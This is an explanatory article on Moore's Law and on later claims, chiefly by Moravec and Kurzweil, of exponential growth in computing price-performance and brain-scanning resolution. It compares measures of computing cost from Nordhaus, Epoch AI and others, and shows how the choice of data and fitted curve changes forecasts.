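# Moore's Law as a model for exponential trend claims about computing and brain scanning

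## Moore's Law and its extension to all information technology

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in its best-known form. It is named after Gordon Moore, who described the pattern in 1965 while directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Engineers, economists and governments have long used it as shorthand for how fast computers improve. Since the late 1980s, some writers on the future of technology, above all the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, have argued that computing power per dollar, computer memory, DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scanners and many other quantities grow in a similar way. They have also used these trends to predict when a computer will have the processing power of a human brain and when a working copy of a brain will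 run on a computer.

Much of the appeal of extending Moore's Law to all information technology comes from the record of Moore's original claim. That claim was more modest than most later versions of it.

### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, such as transistors and resistors. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about the cost of these components. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package however many components it carries, so each extra component lowers the average cost. But past some point, the added complexity makes more of the finished chips defective, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost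 per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level.

Moore wrote that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had risen by roughly a factor of two per year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through just five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. He then extended the line ten years, to 1975. Ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, would take a chip from about 60 components to about 65,000. Moore described the longer-term rate as somewhat uncertain. In the 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he told Gibbs that precision had not mattered to his argument that chips would make electronics cheap.

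In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore reviewed his forecast of ten years earlier and attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines and spacing fitted about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling over 16 years gives about 65,000, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave up less of the surface to insulation and wiring. He expected the first two trends to continue but saw room for only another factor of four from cleverness, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since the first two factors alone amount to a doubling about every 21 months.

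*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, counts the 1965 forecast as wrong. The chip Moore used for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory device that Intel soon withdrew, and his calculation treated it as if it had about 64,000 components. The verdict is harsh, since the forecast missed by a factor of two to four after a rise of a few hundredfold. More importantly, Tuomi points out that Moore changed what he was counting between 1965 and 1975, from the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component to those on the most complex chip available. These counts can differ greatly. In a 1979 paper, Moore plotted Intel's recent chips against the curve, and most fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

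### How "18 months" came in

Other people changed the quantity again. By Tuomi's account, writers in the 1980s began to describe Moore's Law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. By the early 1990s the common version was a doubling of microprocessor power every 18 months, and later that decade it became a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. A processor's power depends on what it does with its components each second, and the computing power that a fixed sum buys also depends on memory, disks, software and market prices, none of which Moore had counted. Any of these versions could be true, but none follows from a count of components.

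Moore denied that the 18-month figure was his. In remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he traced it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who had combined the two-year doubling of components with rising transistor speeds to get an 18-month doubling of computer performance. However, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said that the number of transistors on a chip had in fact doubled every 18 months for a while, because growth had not slowed as quickly as he expected.

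The assumed doubling time greatly affects the projection. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Tuomi compared the last two rates with the growth in transistor counts on Intel's processors, starting from the 2,250 transistors of the company's first processor in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000, and doubling every two years about 52 million. The Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million. Doubling every two years therefore comes close over three decades, although growth was uneven within that period. Tuomi found doubling times that ranged from about 22 months in the first decade to about 54 months across the early Pentium families.

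### Exponential growth in one example

The wider claims use a few mathematical terms that an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that $1,000 buys one unit of computing today and that the amount doubles every two years. It will buy 2 units after two years, 4 after four and 1,024 after twenty. This growth is exponential because the quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, here about 41%, rather than by a constant amount. Its doubling time is two years. A quantity that starts at A and doubles every T years reaches A × 2^(t/T) after t years. Meanwhile, the cost of one unit falls from $1,000 to $500 after two years and $250 after four, so it has a halving time of two years.

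On a linear scale, the first ten years of this growth look almost flat beside the next ten. A logarithmic scale spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The rise from 1 to 32 then takes up the same height as the rise from 32 to 1,024, and the growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

If the technology has a ceiling of 1,000 units, growth starts at the same pace, slows near the ceiling and then levels off, forming an S-curve. The standard formula, 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t/2)), yields 31 units after ten years, compared with 32 for unlimited growth. After thirty years, the formula yields 970.

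In a double exponential, by contrast, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles five times in the first decade, ten times in the second and twenty times in the third, at a steady pace within each decade. The doubling time then shrinks from two years to one year and then to six months. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends upward, while the S-curve flattens.

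| Years from start | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | about 34 billion |

After ten years, the three columns differ by about 3%, less than the error in most data on computer prices. After thirty years, the largest figure is about 35 million times the smallest. A forecaster cannot tell which curve applies from the first decade of data alone.

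### Moravec's charts of computing power per dollar

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first person to extend the idea systematically beyond chips. He wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough for robots to match people. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he began in 1974 with a chart of the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. The price was halving about every 18 months. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he plotted the cost of computing itself, and he updated the chart for *Robot* a decade later.

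The later chart shows how many MIPS (millions of instructions per second) $1,000 bought for about 150 machines from 1900, decades before the first chip, to 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators had become a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, and between 1940 and 1980 the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the doubling time at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. The points curve upward on his logarithmic scale, and he called the growth "faster than exponential". From this he concluded that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

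Moravec replaced Moore's measure, the number of components on a chip, with price-performance, the performance that a unit of money buys. This let him put a desk calculator and a microprocessor on the same chart, which Moore's measure did not allow. It also made the trend depend on much more than chip making, since any improvement in the design, manufacture or pricing of a whole computer counted.

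### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil adopted this measure and proposed a theory to explain its growth, the law of accelerating returns. He introduced the law in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but its fullest short statement is his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which presents it as a law about evolution, with technology as one case. The essay argues that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially, as do its "returns", such as speed or cost-effectiveness. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which adds "a second level of exponential growth", the double exponential. Kurzweil traces the same acceleration through the history of life, from the billions of years that the first cells required to the tens of millions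 in which new body plans appeared during the Cambrian period.

For computing, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. He found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, and he fitted a double-exponential formula to the points. In his account five "paradigms", or basic approaches to building a computer, produced this record in turn:

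1. electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census;
2. machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), which code-breakers used in the Second World War;
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the television network CBS in 1952;
4. computers built from separate transistors, which served the first space launches;
5. integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's Law applies.

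Each paradigm follows an S-curve. Engineers improve it until it nears its limits, and a different approach then takes over. In *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil gave Spicer the example of vacuum tubes, which manufacturers kept shrinking until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. The industry then moved to transistors. In the worked example, the technology with a ceiling of 1,000 units has to be replaced around year 20 by one with a much higher ceiling. If such a replacement arrives every time, the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. Kurzweil therefore agreed with the many engineers who expected Moore's Law to end, which he thought would happen by 2019. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to follow as the sixth paradigm.

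This is a clever answer to the usual objection that no exponential lasts. On this view, exponential improvement ends for each technology but continues across the series. But the historical evidence is four transitions between technologies, all within computing. They make a fifth more plausible but do not guarantee that it will come on time, or that the next technology will improve as fast as the last. Kurzweil's curve and Moravec's are also not independent findings, because the source list for the corresponding chart in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes both Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*.

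The 2005 book presented the theory in full. Its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept the argument and extended the price-performance chart to machines of the 2020s.

### The other curves

If the law holds for any evolutionary process, it should appear in places that have little to do with chips. Kurzweil's 2001 essay offers several:

- **Memory.** He plots both electronic memory and magnetic storage. The second is useful to his case because it depended on mechanical and magnetic advances more than on smaller transistors.
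- **Communications and the internet.** He put the doubling time of wireless capacity at 10 to 11 months. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years of the 1980s, when the public hardly noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. On a logarithmic scale the two steps are the same size.
- **DNA sequencing.** The table behind a chart in the 2005 book, *Growth in Genbank DNA Sequence Data, Base Pairs and Sequences*, starts with about 680,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) in a public database in 1982 and ends with 28.5 billion in 2002. That works out to a doubling about every 16 months.
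- **Miniaturisation.** He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per decade in each linear dimension.
- **Brain scanning.** The 2005 book charts the resolution of scanners that work from outside the skull, which Kurzweil has described as doubling every year.

These series measure different kinds of things. The GenBank figures record how much data scientists have deposited, which depends on their spending as well as the price of sequencing. The choice of unit can also greatly change the measured rate, as it does for miniaturisation. If a technology shrinks in length by a factor of 5.6 per decade, its length halves about every four years. The same shrinkage measured by volume is a factor of 5.6 cubed, or about 176, per decade, so its volume halves about every 16 months.

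Kurzweil nevertheless treats the series as instances of one regularity that is good enough for forecasting. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that he could give a figure for the cost of a MIPS in 2010, the cost of sequencing a base pair in 2012 or the resolution of brain scanning in 2014, and that it was likely to be correct. He compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The comparison explains how many unpredictable projects can produce a smooth trend, but it does not show that any particular field has one. It also fits a field with a few large projects much less well than it fits the worldwide computer industry.

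### Why brain scanning matters to the argument

A good part of Kurzweil's forecast depends on brain scanning. In 2001 he wrote that computing power is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence in a machine, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. He described several ways to get that software, among them training large neural networks, and thought the most compelling was to copy the brain, the one design already known to work. Growth in scanning would supply that design for the hardware that growth in computing made available.

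Kurzweil proposed three ways to obtain the brain's design. The first is to freeze a brain at or near death, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one. The second is to scan a living brain from outside with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or similar methods. The third, which he considered the most practical for capturing every detail, is to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He answered those who thought the task hopelessly large by citing the Human Genome Project, which critics had once calculated would take thousands of years at the speeds then available. The precedent supports his case only if scanning has improved at something like the pace of sequencing. Kurzweil expected such improvement, reasoning in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that massive computation is the main element in higher-resolution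 imaging.

In the same article he distinguished two uses for a brain scan. The first is to learn how the brain processes information and build machines on the same principles. He wrote that researchers do not need to see every connection for this, because each region is highly repetitive. The second is to re-create a particular brain, including its memories, in a computer. This requires the position, connections and contents of all its neurons (nerve cells), and the chemical concentrations at its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

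The second use is now called brain emulation, meaning a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, not only its outward behaviour. A chatbot that imitates a person's writing is not an emulation, however close the likeness, because nothing inside it has to correspond to what happens in that person's head. The computing required depends greatly on the level of detail, so two forecasters can mean quite different machines by "brain-scale" computers. Moravec's estimate for the brain assumed efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, and he thought it was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves.

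### Questions for judging an exponential claim

Judging a claim of this kind requires first knowing what is growing. The quantity described by Moore's Law changed several times in thirty years while the name stayed the same, and "computing power per dollar" doesn't specify which calculations count or whose dollars pay for them. It is then necessary to know which machines are on the chart, who chose them, and whether a straight line, an S-curve or a double exponential fits the data best. Even a good fit is a poor guide to the future without a margin of error, so the assessment must also consider how far such projections have missed in the past.

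If computing has improved for reasons peculiar to chips, its long record is weak evidence about brain scanners, and scanning needs a record of its own. That record has to be checked separately for scanners that image living brains, devices that record the activity of neurons, and methods that map the brain's wiring in preserved tissue, since progress in one need not bring progress in the others. A date is worth estimating only after these checks, and it will depend on how much computing and how detailed a scan a brain turns out to require.

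## Choosing a measure for the cost of computation

Computing power and the price paid for it can each be defined in several ways, and the choice of definitions can reverse the trend in computing power per dollar. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked the cost of computing on general-purpose processors (CPUs) from 2000 to 2022, using four versions of one standard test. After 2015, the cost fell by about 11% a year on one version and rose by about 15% a year on another.

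### Measures of performance

The number of transistors on a chip is the simplest measure because finding it doesn't require running a program. It leaves out how fast the transistors switch, how much useful work they do and what the chip costs. Until about 2004, more transistors reliably brought more speed. Under Dennard scaling, a chip's power consumption depended on its area rather than its number of transistors, so designers could double the count without using more power. When Dennard scaling failed, heat kept them from raising clock speeds further, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, calculated that between 1982 and 2001 performance grew about 18% a year faster than Moore's Law implied. In Coyle and Hampton's later data, performance grew more slowly than Moore's Law in every period.

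Moravec's unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), measures speed directly. A processor whose clock ticks 100 million times a second and that needs two ticks per instruction runs at 50 MIPS. But the amount of work an instruction does varies between designs. One design may have 200 to 400 different instructions and another only 30 to 50 simpler ones, so the simpler machine must execute more instructions to do the same job.

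Calculations per second per $1,000, the measure that Moravec and Kurzweil charted, brings in the price as well. To rate machines from different eras on one scale, Moravec used a formula that Nordhaus reproduces:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The first bracket is an estimate of how much information one operation handles. The second is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. The formula's great advantage is that these quantities exist for almost every computer since 1940. However, it leaves out software and much of what a modern computer does besides arithmetic.

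Studies of AI chips mostly use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Chip makers publish the maximum FLOP/s for most products. This maximum does not account for the time a chip spends waiting for data from memory. It also means little unless the analyst specifies how many binary digits (bits) each number has.

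Performance per watt compares performance with power consumption instead of purchase price, which matters to anyone short of electricity or cooling. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the fastest data-centre chip released each year from 2007 to 2025 by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Performance per watt in 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.6 years. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a doubling time of three to four years for a much wider set of over 4,000 graphics chips.

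The cost of a finished task is the measure closest to what a buyer wants, but tasks change over time. Nordhaus explains that an ideal index would weight every task by its economic importance, but nobody has the data for that. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of test programs. One from 2000 included chess, word processing and quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved at 46% a year on one and 27% a year on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference to him.

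The conflicting results after 2015 come from a benchmark of this kind. Its "speed" scores measure how long a computer takes to finish one task, and its "rate" scores measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Extra cores help a computer run many tasks at once but may not speed up a single task. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of computing halved about every six years when measured by the rate score for whole-number arithmetic, but rose when measured by the speed score for floating-point arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI computing and the chip shortages after 2020 contributed to the increase. Their sample also contains disproportionately many expensive servers, so neither result describes ordinary laptops.

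### What "per dollar" leaves open

Inflation is the most familiar complication. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a calculation fell about 7 trillion-fold relative to general prices and 73 trillion-fold relative to wages between 1850 and 2006. The figures differ by a factor of ten because wages rose faster than prices. The adjustment matters much less over a few years.

The price may also be a purchase price or a cost per hour. To get an hourly figure, Nordhaus assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Under these assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs about $200 a year to own, or 10 cents an hour, before running costs. If it ran day and night, the $200 would come to about 2 cents an hour. FLOP/s per dollar measures the speed that a dollar buys, regardless of hours of use. The total number of calculations per dollar depends on how long and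 how hard the owner runs the machine.

Rental prices also reflect competition. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of Amazon's cloud computers in the UK, adjusted for performance. It fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Anyone using rental prices to measure technical progress would count the 2013 drop as progress, although much of it may have come from Amazon accepting a lower margin.

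The choice between pricing the chip and pricing the whole system matters because the other parts improve at different rates. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The difference paid for the disk, case, assembly and software. Nordhaus estimated the effect by assuming that computation made up all of a computer's value in 1965 and a quarter in 2005. Leaving out the other parts would then raise the yearly fall in price from 45% to 48%, which compounds to a factor of four over forty years.

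Performance figures for chips are nearly always peaks. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia bases its figures on a "boost" clock speed, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats. They still use peak figures because no real benchmark covers every chip since 2007. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, as long as the gap between peak and achieved speed has not widened.

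Numerical precision can distort a trend more than any of these. Halving the number of bits per number usually doubles a chip's speed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, a version of Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the comparison starts with 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 and ends with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in 2024. The later figure also assumes a shortcut for data in which half the values are zero. The lower precision accounts for roughly a factor of four and the shortcut for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, and the doubling time lengthens from 0.8 years to 1.1. AI programs can often use 4-bit numbers, so they do benefit from the lower precision, but chip makers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

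Finally, an analyst can track either the best product on sale or the average of what people buy. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once and now do most AI work. They had no data on how much computing each supplied, so they tried several assumptions. The combined cost after 2015 halved about every 16 years if GPUs supplied 5% of computing by 2022, and about every 3.6 years if they supplied 50%.

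### Nordhaus's series from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus faced all of these choices in compiling the longest careful record of computing costs, which covers 253 devices over more than 150 years. He measured performance relative to a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. For the oldest machines he used addition times. For later ones he used Moravec's formula and a similar one by the engineer Kenneth Knight, followed by MIPS and finally modern benchmarks. He linked these scales into one continuous index, then divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its performance and adjusted for inflation.

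Nordhaus considers the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. His evidence on the abacus includes a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in about 75 seconds and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

An index that chains different tests together could drift far from the truth over a trillion-fold change. To check for this, Nordhaus had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. The chained index gave a very close figure of 410 billion, although the test covers only arithmetic.

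The cost of computing hardly changed before the Second World War, then began to fall steeply, with the statistical break in 1944. The halving times below follow from the rates Nordhaus estimated for each period.

| Period | Halving time of the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
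| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

These figures support the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001, but they do not show steady acceleration. Progress slowed for three decades before it sped up, and Nordhaus could not determine when or why the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s occurred.

From 1969 to 2004, the US government's official price index for computers halved in real terms every three years or more, while the cost of computing in Nordhaus's series halved about every 16 months. The official index tracks the prices of a computer's features, such as its memory and disk, rather than the cost of a set task. It also covers machines that increasingly did things other than compute.

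Comparing these studies by doubling time avoids the problem that their percentage growth rates use logarithms with different bases. Nordhaus reports rates in natural logarithms, so his "64 percent per year" after 1980 means that a dollar bought about 90% more computing each year. Coyle and Hampton use logarithms to base 10, so their rate of about 8% a year for GPUs after 2015 means about 21% more computing per dollar each year.

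### Two estimates from Epoch AI

By the 2010s, the most relevant price for AI was that of GPUs, which barely appear in the older series. In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each model's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price, fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The fit gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many units it sold.

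The doubling time depended on which GPUs from the list were counted. It was 2.07 years for the 26 GPU models that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, and 2.95 years for the models with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the rate for AI researchers was faster partly because laboratories had switched from middling GPUs to the best ones. With only 26 models, the difference from the full list could also be due to chance. Epoch AI therefore recommended about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time.

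The later series from Epoch AI measures the performance buyers received per dollar, using 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, which weights each chip by its share of spending. The price is for the chip or card, not a full server. Performance is again the published peak, but multiplied by the number of bits per operation, so that switching to numbers with fewer bits does not by itself raise the result. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still gives that figure.

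Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Three years with a single change of generation give little basis for estimating a trend. Using only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of about two years. Epoch AI's range of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes the older estimate of 2.07 years for AI researchers' GPUs. The fall from 2.46 to 1.7 years is therefore weak evidence that chips have begun to improve faster. The two figures also cover different chips, weights and precisions, as well as different years.

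Even in the newer series, performance per dollar depends on whose costs are counted. Google's TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own data centres, delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar. Some of this advantage arises because Epoch AI prices the chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

### Separate trends within one chip

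A single figure for "performance" also hides differences in how quickly the parts of a chip improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a separate trend to each characteristic. The per-dollar doubling times in the table are calculated from the yearly growth rates they report.

| Characteristic | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
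|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| Speed, 32-bit | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Speed, 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 3.79 | 14.4 |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 9.2 |
| Release price | 5.03 | |
| Power consumption | about 15 | |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the chip and its main memory. It has grown much more slowly than 16-bit speed, so a program that does little calculation on each piece of data now leaves more of the chip idle. The useful measure for such a program is bandwidth per dollar, which has improved by less than 8% a year.

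The 64-bit figures show that progress can stop for one group of users while it continues for others. The 64-bit speed of chips with many 64-bit units doubled about every two years. But Nvidia has used the chip space for lower-precision AI arithmetic instead, and the 64-bit speed of its fastest chips has fallen since 2022. Scientists who need 64-bit precision for their simulations have gained little from the recent boom. In 2025, AMD's best chip was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

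Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, compared with 30% in Epoch AI's studies from 2023 and 2024. They give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices of many kinds, while they covered only the product line that most AI developers use. Epoch AI also counted ordinary arithmetic units separately from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip had tensor cores, arguing that the two kinds of unit compete for the same space. That figure suits AI programs but overstates the speed that many other programs can reach. The prices Del Sozzo and colleagues used are also rough. Nvidia seldom publishes list prices for these chips, so they left about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar trends, and they did not adjust for inflation.

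### Rising prices in 2026

All of these series end by 2025, and hardware prices rose sharply in 2026 because of a shortage of memory, which every computer needs and AI chips use in large amounts. Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported in July that contract prices had already risen for several quarters, which puts the start of the climb at around the end of 2025. According to TrendForce figures in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), contract prices for DRAM, the standard working memory, rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with another 20% expected in the fourth. Together these rises would triple the price in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower forecast, also from the market research firm TrendForce, of 10–15% for the fourth quarter,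 which would still leave the price about 2.8 times as high. TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'* reports that the laptop maker XMG was paying close to six times the pre-shortage price.

GPU prices then rose too. In July, Nvidia raised its graphics card prices for the third time that year, by up to 30%, according to Saleem (2026) in *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year*. In November, Hively (2026) still expected little relief in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*. In 2025, by contrast, not all AI chips had become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the price of Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

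Rising prices can offset some or all of the gain in performance per dollar from faster chips. Suppose a dollar would buy 49% more performance after a year if prices held steady. If prices rise by 15% instead, the gain shrinks to about 30% (1.49 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30), and the doubling time at that pace lengthens from 1.7 to 2.7 years. If prices rise by 30%, the gain is about 15% and the doubling time about five years. If they rise by more than 49%, a dollar buys less performance than it did a year earlier.

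A long forecast depends on whether prices keep rising. If prices jump by 15% once, the line on a logarithmic scale drops a little and then climbs as steeply as before, and each later milestone arrives about four months late. If prices rose by 15% every year, the slope would change, and twenty years would bring a gain of less than 200-fold instead of several thousand-fold. The present rise looks more like a single jump. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts of slower increases, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, but not of a return to the old price.

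A measure that covers only the processor can miss much of the cost of computation. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total grows by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go to everything else, including processors and buildings. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which $48 would go to everything else.

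### Twenty years from the same starting point

The choice of measure matters most when a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose that $1,000 buys one unit of computing today. The table shows how much it would buy in twenty years at each of the doubling times found above.

| Source and measure | Doubling time (years) | Units after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, calculations per second per $1,000 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
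| Epoch AI, average AI chip bought, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | about 3,500 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 | about 900 |
| Epoch AI, all GPU models, 2006–2021 | 2.46 | about 280 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar | 9.2 | about 4.5 |

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gave yearly doubling as the approximate rate for information technologies in general. Yearly doubling produces a millionfold gain in twenty years, about 300 times as much computing as the fastest of the recent rates, which doubles every 1.7 years. At that recent rate, a millionfold gain takes 34 years, and at a doubling time of 2.46 years it takes 49. Whether even those estimates apply to a brain-scale computer depends on how much of its time the program spends calculating rather than waiting for memory.

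## Collecting the data points and fitting a curve

A doubling time is calculated from a curve fitted to data points, so it depends on which machines the data include and what shape of curve the analyst chose. Kurzweil's 49 calculators and computers are a good test case because he published the formula he fitted to them in 2001, and we can now compare it with a quarter of a century of newer hardware.

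### Which machines go on the chart

Kurzweil described his machines as "famous", which is a weak basis for selecting them, because a computer can become famous for being the first of its kind or for predicting an election on television without being good value for money. The source list for the 2005 version of the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes online timelines, magazine articles and several histories of computing, but gives no criterion for picking machines from them. Someone else could use the same sources and choose a different set of 49 machines.

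Comparing machines from different eras also requires a common unit, and for the oldest machines both the performance and the price are partly guesses. The tabulators of the 1890 census counted holes in punched cards, and whoever compiles the data has to decide how many "calculations" that amounts to. The code-breaking machines of the Second World War were never sold, so they have no market price. Such decisions can change the trend. Kurzweil found that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus, who chose other machines and included their running costs, found no clear trend before 1945.

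The compiler must also decide whether to plot the best machine available at each date or a typical one. The blog post *transcending moores law* (2009), which extends Kurzweil's chart to 2016, describes every dot as the price-performance "frontier" of its day. A series of record holders is easier to compile, because the compiler can ignore any machine that did not beat the best so far. But such a series can never fall, so if the compiler enters one machine at ten times its true performance, the series will omit every real record until the technology has improved tenfold.

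Mixing record holders with typical machines distorts short series most. If the best machine always offers three times the value of a typical one, and both double in value every two years, each rises 32-fold over ten years. A series that starts with a typical machine and ends with the best one rises 96-fold, which looks like a doubling time of 1.5 years. The same error hardly shows over a century, because Kurzweil's formula rises by about 48 doublings between 1900 and 2000, and a factor of three adds fewer than two.

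Some charts also mix measurements with forecasts. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of processor clock speeds whose trend line for 2001 to 2016 came from an industry projection. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, actual clock speeds fell well short of that line.

Kurzweil rebuilt his computing series in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The new series covers 1939 to 2023 and includes only programmable computers, to make the machines easier to compare. Each point is now the best price-performance achieved, measured per 2023 dollar. Kurzweil says that rough figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

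These rules are clearer, but the new chart leaves out the slow early decades that gave the 2001 curve much of its bend. Kurzweil now describes the result as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. He gives a doubling time of about 16 months. In 2001 he reported a doubling time of one year and used a formula in which that time kept shrinking.

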